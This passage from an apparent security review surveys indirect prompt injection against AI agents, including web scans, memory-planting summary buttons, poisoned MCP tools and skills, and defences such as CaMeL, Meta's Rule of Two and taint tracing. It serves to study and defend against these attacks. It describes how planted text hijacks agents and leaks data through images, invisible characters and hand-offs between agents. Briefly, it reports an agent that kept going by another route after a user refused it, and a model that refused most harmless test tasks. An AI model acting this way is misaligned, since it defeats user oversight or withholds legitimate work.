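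The instructions were also highly repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the cases. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint saw shared templates in their own scan and took them as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Copying would explain many of them equally well, since a site owner who wants to annoy crawlers can reuse somebody else's line. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, appeared on 373 hosts.

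Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page given in four formats ranging from plain text to the full server response. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), including six in which the model did so despite identifying the injection. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, because reducing a page to plain text also removes the signs that its author had hidden some of the words.

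These low rates show that the text now on the web is mostly crude. In the attack tests on current models, skilled attackers who kept revising their text did far better. The search method also favoured crude text because it looked for phrases such as a command to disregard earlier instructions, so it is unsurprising that 99% of the cases tried to override the model's task directly. The search would have missed a planted message that reads like a polite request from the user.

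### Two readings of similar evidence

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl for prompt injections. Its staff looked for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether the text fitted the page around it, and checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, promotion, or attempts to control how AI systems summarise a page or to keep crawlers away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections tried to steal data, but Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

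Google's most widely noticed figure was a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no totals, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also did not say whether it had adjusted for the size of the archive, whose monthly snapshots vary between two and three billion pages.

Unit 42 reached a more alarming conclusion from data that its parent company's products collect. It found 22 techniques for building or hiding planted text and wrote that attackers were "actively" weaponising the method. It classified 28.6% of the cases as seeking irrelevant output, 14.2% as aiming to destroy data and 9.5% as trying to get past content moderation.

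The disagreement is partly about definitions. Unit 42 rates severity by what the text asks for, so every request to delete files is critical, however unlikely it is to work. It also rated a copyright notice on a personal website critical because the text aimed at AI readers appeared to seek sensitive information. Google found similar requests to delete files and judged most of them to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Intent is reasonable to measure when nobody can see the results, but the share of cases rated critical is then weak evidence of danger.

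The two also looked in different places. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and it would miss planted text that a hostile site shows only to AI agents. Palo Alto Networks sees pages that its customers and products come across, which probably include more fraud than a random sample of the web.

### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Ordinary businesses are behind some of the most sophisticated planted prompts. Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation in the assistant's memory. The companies, none of them criminal groups, worked in finance, health, law and other fields, and one sold security products.

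The method uses buttons that offer a summary of an article. Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the article and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that note, it can affect answers to questions about other topics weeks later.

A role tag cannot help here, just as it cannot with a pasted article, because the text arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft compares the practice to adware and traced it to free software that its makers advertise as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

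Microsoft did not measure how many assistants stored the notes, or whether anyone received a slanted recommendation as a result. Its story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on such advice is invented. The company says the technique's success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce earlier behaviour in Copilot. The count covers only links in email, though, not clicks on the same buttons on websites.

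Microsoft also warns that a site an assistant has learned to trust may have a comment section where anyone can write.

### Tool servers and agent skills

Agents also take in text when their owners install tools. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security, a software security company, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. These included agent skills, packages from the public registries npm and PyPI, and servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

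| Share of flagged items | Tool servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool, for example in its description. Publishers could therefore write into the model's context, and the agent's own permissions let it carry out their instructions. Ox found that 44% of the flagged skills contained instructions to send data out.

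These percentages apply only to components that Ox had already flagged as suspicious. The share among all components of a kind is

P(injection) = P(flagged) × P(injection | flagged)

if injection appears only in flagged items. Suppose that Ox had flagged one tool server in a hundred. The 22% would then amount to 2.2 servers in every thousand. Someone who read the figure as "22% of tool servers contain prompt injection" would be wrong by a factor of 100. The true factor depends on the share of servers that Ox flagged.

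The rates within flagged items still allow some comparison, since both rows of the table have the same base. Among these items, text aimed at the model was more common than code that runs on installation, so a scanner that looks only for hostile code would miss a good part of the problem. The 0% for skills is not very surprising, because a skill is mainly written instructions and usually has nothing to install.

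Ox also found that such tools are hard to check. It could identify a source owner for 70% of the MCP servers, against 93% of the npm packages. Two-thirds of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, so outsiders could not verify their code. In addition, 82% were malicious in the first version that Ox saw. For those servers, a company that approves a tool once and then watches for suspicious changes would have no clean version to compare them with.

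### Successes that nobody reports

None of the reports of planted text confirms that a victim lost money or data, but that doesn't mean no attack has succeeded. The number of successes that become public is roughly

N × p × d × r

where N is the number of planted texts that reach an agent, p is the chance that one works, d is the share of successes that someone notices, and r is the share of those that the victim or vendor makes public. If 100,000 texts reached agents and 1% worked, there would be 1,000 successes. If victims noticed 2% of them and published a tenth of those, the public would hear of two. These numbers are invented, but d is probably low in practice. A reader cannot see that a summary has left something out, and an agent that leaks data with its owner's login may leave records that look like normal use.

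The scans also looked in different places from where the demonstrated attacks arrived. Zenity's attacks came in emails and calendar invitations, and EchoLeak came in an email, but Google's scan and the one by Khodayari and colleagues searched public web pages. Only a mail provider can search private mailboxes at that scale, and Microsoft's search looked only for links with pre-written prompts. A low count of serious attacks on the web is therefore weak evidence about how many reach mailboxes.

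Commercial interests affect the reports too. Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, Ox Security and Manifold sell protection, and Unit 42's report lists four Palo Alto products in its opening summary. Google gains if people trust AI assistants, so its finding that most planted text is unsophisticated suits its business. That finding is more credible because Khodayari and colleagues, who had no product to promote, reached much the same result from the same archive. Google nevertheless expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents have become more valuable targets and criminals can now automate their work with AI.

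## System designs that limit the damage, and how well they test

In most of the attacks on deployed products, the model's output did harm because ordinary software acted on it, for example by displaying a link, running code or sending an email. Developers control that software, so they can limit the harm even if no training makes the model resist every planted instruction. Lynch and Harang gave three rules for doing so:

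1. Assume prompt injection. The design has to hold up on the day an attempt succeeds.
2. "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it." A hijacked model can put anything from its context into its output, including private emails and passwords.
3. "Once tainted, always untrusted." A summary of a hostile email deserves no more trust than the email itself, and neither does a decision the model makes after reading the summary.

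### An assistant that reads email

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads their mail and can send messages. Maria, a buyer, asks it to find a supplier's latest message and tell Tom in accounts how much the company owes. Many people besides Maria can add text to the assistant's context by emailing her.

| Input | Who writes it | Trust it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The company's developers and the tools' publishers | High, once someone has read them |
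| Maria's request | Maria, plus the author of anything she pastes in | High, except for pasted text |
| Internal email | Colleagues, or an intruder using a colleague's account | Medium |
| Outside email, attachments and invitations | Anyone who has Maria's address | None |
| Saved notes | The model, after reading any of the above | No more than the least trusted text it had read |

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) analyse an assistant of this kind in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They expect an attacker to try to leak private information, send messages in the user's name, or hide messages from the user. If the model freely chooses its next step after reading outside mail, tainted data can influence any action it can take.

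| Action | What an attacker could do with it | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Show Maria an answer | Mislead her, or leak data through a link or image | Block images and links from unknown sites |
| Search the mailbox | Bring private messages into the context | Search outside and internal mail separately |
| Write to a colleague | Ask Tom to approve a false payment | Fix the recipient in advance, and show Maria the draft |
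| Write to an outsider | Send private messages out | Allow only known addresses, with approval |
| Delete or move mail | Hide a security warning | Remove the permission |
| Save a note | Affect later conversations | Save nothing after reading outside mail |

A low attack success rate does not make these controls unnecessary. Say that Maria receives 200 outside emails a day, that 1 in 1,000 is hostile, and that each hostile email succeeds 0.2% of the time. These figures are invented. In a year she receives 73,000 outside emails, of which 73 are hostile, and the chance of at least one success is

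1 − (1 − 0.002)⁷³ ≈ 14%

If each hostile email succeeds 2% of the time, the chance rises to about 77%. A company with 100 such mailboxes should expect about 15 successful attacks a year at the lower rate and about 146 at the higher one.

The two percentages assume that the attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. If all 73 emails contain the same text and the model resists it, none will work, but an attacker who finds a text that works can send it again.

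### Autonomy and taint tracing

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* ranks systems from level 0, a single model call, to level 3, a free-running loop. The higher the level, the harder it is to know where the mail Maria receives from outside ends up. The paper describes tracking this with taint tracing, in which the software marks a run that has received untrusted data, then either blocks sensitive tools or requires someone to authorise them again.

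| Level | The email assistant at this level | Following the outside text | Controls NVIDIA suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maria pastes in one email and gets a summary | It goes into one answer | Standard security for the programming interface |
| 1 | Each morning, software fetches new mail, the model summarises it, and software displays the summary | The path is the same every day, so a developer traces it once | Order the steps so that untrusted data never enters a sensitive tool |
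| 2 | The model sorts each email as invoice, meeting or other, and fixed steps follow for each kind | A developer can list all the paths and examine those that carry outside mail | Isolate or clean the data, and consider manual approval |
| 3 | The model searches, reads and sends in any order until it decides it has finished | An email read early on can affect every later step | Trace taint while the system runs, clean untrusted data, and consider manual approval |

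NVIDIA considers taint tracing almost intractable in the general case at level 3. A crude version still works there, in which the software sets a flag when the assistant opens an outside email and from then on blocks it from sending anything without approval. But Maria's assistant opens outside mail in nearly every task, so she would have to approve nearly every message. A finer version marks each piece of data separately, which requires a different agent design.

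A higher level does not necessarily mean more risk. An agent that runs freely but has no sensitive tools can do little beyond misinforming its user, while a simple chain of calls is dangerous if it feeds outside mail directly into a payment tool.

### Permissions, separation and fixed actions

The easiest control is to remove any access the assistant does not need. NVIDIA advises companies to match an agent's permissions to those of the person using it, and to issue access tokens that expire quickly and cover only the task. A cautious version of Maria's assistant could read one folder and write drafts but not send or delete anything, so Maria would have to send every message herself.

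Permissions cannot show who wanted an action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. An assistant with permission to write to Tom can also send him a message that an attacker wrote.

The rule about what the model can see implies that developers should keep sensitive data separate from untrusted data. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* describes a system that stored posts from a public forum alongside confidential documents. An attacker's post contained hidden instructions. Another user's search returned the post together with the confidential documents, and the model encoded the documents in its answer in a form that the browser would leak. If the developers had sent the posts and the documents to the model in separate calls,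 the hijacked call would have had nothing confidential to leak.

For email, NVIDIA suggests excluding outside messages or making them a separate source that the user selects. This makes some questions impossible to answer in one step, such as whether a supplier's offer fits an internal budget. The separation also fails if another model later reads both results, because the result from the outside mail is still tainted.

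Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a test for a whole session. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

Maria's assistant has all three. Meta applies the rule to a similar bot and suggests three ways to satisfy it. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it could limit C by writing only to trusted recipients or by sending only drafts that a person has checked.

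The rule is easy to apply, and it would have flagged EchoLeak, where Copilot read outside mail, had access to private files and could send data out through an image. But each way of satisfying the rule has a drawback. The test environment is useless to Maria, and attackers can take over trusted senders' accounts. That often leaves human approval, and Meta warns that a user may confirm blindly. Meta also admits that some popular uses fit the rule badly, such as background jobs with nobody present to approve anything.

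An application can also limit the model to a fixed list of actions. NVIDIA recommends that an application run code written by the model only in isolation. The application should interpret the model's output and map it to a set of approved functions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a strict form of this, the action-selector pattern, in which the model picks from the list and never reads the results. Their example is a shop's chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. Planted text in the shop's data cannot steer the bot because the bot never reads it. For the same reason, such a bot could not summarise Maria's mail.

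A list of allowed actions is only as safe as the most powerful action on it. Coding agents often need permission to run tests or install packages, and NVIDIA found that either permission can let an attacker run any code they supply. An email assistant has the same problem if it is allowed to forward messages to any address.

### Sandboxes, links and images

A sandbox, such as a virtual machine, isolates a program from the rest of the computer and the network. Blocking outbound connections slowed Nvidia's testers in 2026 but did not stop them, because agents could still reveal credentials in the chat window. Nvidia also warns that an agent able to write files can plant commands in a settings file for another program to run later, so the sandbox has to limit where the agent can write.

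Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox would protect Maria's computer from a malicious attachment, but it would not stop stolen text from leaving in an ordinary email, since the assistant has to be able to send email.

Links and images need their own control, because a chat window that displays them can leak data, as it did in EchoLeak. Johann Rehberger published the image method in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's red team was still finding it in applications years later. The team recommends one or more of these measures:

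- Load images only from a fixed list of sites.
- Show the full address of a link before opening it, or make the user copy it.
- Remove links and formatting code from the model's output.
- As a last resort, switch off active content altogether.

Maria would lose some convenience, such as a working link to a supplier's invoice page. An attacker could also hide the data elsewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injected instruction can make the model hide private information in a draft reply using invisible characters. Removing these characters from outgoing mail would take little extra work.

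### People who approve by habit

Many of these designs ask a person to confirm an action as the last step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think confirmation suits an email assistant fairly well, because the user expects the action and can read a draft at a desk without much trouble. Checking a message by voice on a phone is much harder. They also warn against waiving the check for messages inside the company. That would still stop data from leaving, but an attacker could use the assistant to ask a colleague to ignore a security alert.

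The evidence suggests that people are poor at checking an agent's commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, but most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone proves little. The software blog Hyrax reports a direct test in which human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was replacing manual review with the classifier as the default, so it had an interest in the result, but the gap is very large.

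If Maria caught malicious drafts at the testers' average rate, her yearly chance of at least one successful attack would fall only from 14% to about 12%, or from 77% to 72%. A filter that caught 89% would reduce it to about 1.6% or 15%, respectively. Both calculations assume that catch rates measured on commands also hold for emails, and that attackers do not adapt to the filter, although they did adapt in many tests of defences.

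Fatigue explains only part of why user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and linked 105 of them to user review. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports fall into both groups. For example, a prompt to run a script called "setup" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

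Refusing a request does not always stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes a user who turned down several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and was unsure whether it still respected the limit. The study suggests showing how easily an action can be undone and asking for extra confirmation when it cannot be. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that an approval request restate what the user wanted, apply to one exact action, and show what that action and the steps before it would do together. Maria's prompt would then show her request, the recipient, the full text, and a warning that the amount came from an outside email.

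People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual approval prompts. Hyrax cites Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes and about 3% of individual prompts, though plans may be wrong more often. An agent that fixes its plan before it reads any outside mail could ask for approval once, when no attacker has yet influenced it.

### Planning before reading

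Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their six design patterns on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

| Pattern | In Maria's assistant | What a hostile email can still do |
|---|---|---|
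| Action-selector | The model turns her request into a ready-made command and never reads the result | Nothing through the model |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before opening any mail | Change the text of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate call examines each email and may answer only yes or no to "Is this an invoice?" | Get itself counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another, without tools, reads the mail | Falsify the value that the reading model returns |
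| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that handles the mail | Falsify the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes her request once the model has turned it into a search | Affect the answer as before, because this pattern guards against hostile text in the request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect planning in advance to have little downside for most email tasks, because the order of steps seldom needs to depend on what a stranger wrote. It works well for a request to send Tom the amount due, but badly for a request to "deal with whatever the supplier wants", which lets the email's writer choose the action.

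### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines a dual-LLM design with taint tracking for each piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains CaMeL's parts, which would handle Maria's request as follows.

1. A privileged model receives Maria's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

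```
message = find_latest_email(sender="supplier")
amount = quarantined_model("What is the amount due?", message)
send_email(to="Tom", body=amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The email goes into the variable `message`, and the privileged model never sees it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount.
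4. The interpreter attaches two labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Values computed from others keep their labels, so `amount` carries the mark of an outside email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may well follow it, but all it can do is return a strange value for `amount`. The program has no step that forwards anything, and the email cannot add one.

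The policies guard against a program that takes the right step with data the attacker chose. If Maria had asked for a reply to the address given in the email, the attacker would have chosen the recipient. A policy that accepts only recipients from a trusted source would deny the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL blocks. CaMeL meets all three of Nvidia's rules because it allows for a hijacked reader, keeps the planner away from the attacker's text and carries taint along with the data.

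### CaMeL on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four settings (office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack) and 35 attacker goals. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a rival design, compares CaMeL with an undefended agent on AgentDojo.

| | Undefended agent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 63.5% | 30.0% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 48.3% | 33.4% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 30.7% | 0% |

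CaMeL stopped every attack but lost more than half of the useful work. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 tasks. The paper's own design completed 59 tasks but let a few attacks through. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* is much more favorable, describing CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of model and the preparation of the tools. CaMeL's planner must write code for data it has not seen, so it needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add this format to every tool description to get reasonable results, as the original evaluation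 had done.

A better planner loses less task performance when CaMeL is added. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents, with one agent directing the others, and tested five models with and without CaMeL in every agent.

| Model | Tasks done, undefended | Tasks done, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
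| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test. Its score on the tasks it accepted fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's useful work by 13 points and prevented no attack that would otherwise have succeeded. GPT-5.5 may still need it, because this test used fixed attacks, and Gray Swan's stronger ones sometimes succeeded against the same model. Unlike a model's own resistance, CaMeL's protection also doesn't depend on how an attack is worded.

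Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had fixed its steps before seeing the data, and the need for another step became clear only afterwards. If the supplier's email said that the invoice was in a second message, an ordinary agent would look for it, but a CaMeL program would not unless the planner had allowed for this. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a screen. On 17 tasks, output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, though the defended agent was allowed five passes.

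### Where CaMeL leaks

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the few attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In their demonstration, three agents each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a third directed them. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The directing agent correctly handled the summary as untrusted data, but then pasted it into the instruction for the notification agent. That agent treated the instruction as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted text and added an email-sending step to its program.

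The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it. Its task completion rate was lower than ordinary CaMeL's, by 7 points with GPT-5.5 and about 15 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same separation matters for Maria's assistant once it hands work to a second agent, such as one that books meetings.

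Several weaknesses remain inside a single agent. Untrusted data can still choose among the branches that a program already contains. If the program pays invoices marked urgent, for example, the supplier can trigger payment by marking one urgent. The interpreter can also miss some indirect dependencies and label an untrusted value as trusted, which is a flaw in the implementation rather than the idea. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their attack results show how well it protects the choice of actions, but not the data inside them. Protecting that data depends on someone writing good policies for each tool.

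Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL's policies judge one tool call at a time. A company might want a rule that covers the whole run, for instance that no payment request goes to Tom before someone has matched the invoice to an order. Their extension checks the program against such rules before the program runs, and sends it back to the planner if it breaks one. In a test based on a security team's work, the extension caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows what the extension adds but doesn't measure how often CaMeL fails in practice.

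### Adaptive attacks and vague requests

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that revised its text after learning only whether the last attempt had worked. Filters that had looked strong against fixed attacks did much worse against this attacker. On GPT-4o-mini, one filter stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the revised ones.

Defences that restrict actions resisted attacks better. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent limits the agent's tool calls to those the user's request calls for, and ROPE checks where sensitive arguments came from. Both reduced task completion by at most 7 points. The adaptive attacker succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Some of the researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be stronger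 evidence.

Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was less specific. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks into those where the user gives the action and every detail, those where some details come from a document, and those where the document decides the action, such as carrying out everything on a to-do list. In the last kind, an injected instruction needs no disguise because the user has already asked the model to do what the document says. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on these tasks, against 63.9% and 43.3% on the more specific kinds. Against the filter just mentioned, the adaptive attacker succeeded 54.2% of the time when the document decided the action and 17.3% when the user had specified everything.

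Progent and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% on every kind of task. On vague tasks, Progent often allowed the assistant only to read, which is safe but leaves the user's request undone. ROPE accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user, which an injected value rarely does. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five other defences on more open-ended tasks, and every defended GPT-4o agent completed far fewer than the undefended one. AgentDojo's scores may therefore understate how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness to people who give it vague instructions. Maria can lower her own risk by naming the recipient and the action herself.

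### The wrong amount

None of these designs would stop the supplier, or someone posing as the supplier, from writing a false amount in the email. CaMeL would read the amount correctly, label it as coming from outside and send it to Tom, because sending a number to a permitted colleague breaks no rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that planning in advance cannot protect the text of a message, and Meta says its rule does not cover misinformation.

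Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a stricter guarantee from the theory of information flow, under which changes to untrusted input have no effect on what an agent does or says, except possibly on whether it finishes. An assistant with that guarantee could not tell Tom what the email said, because its answer would have to be the same whatever the supplier wrote.

The label still helps because the software can use it to tell Tom that the figure came from an unverified email. Tom can then compare the figure with the purchase order, as an accounts department would with a paper invoice.
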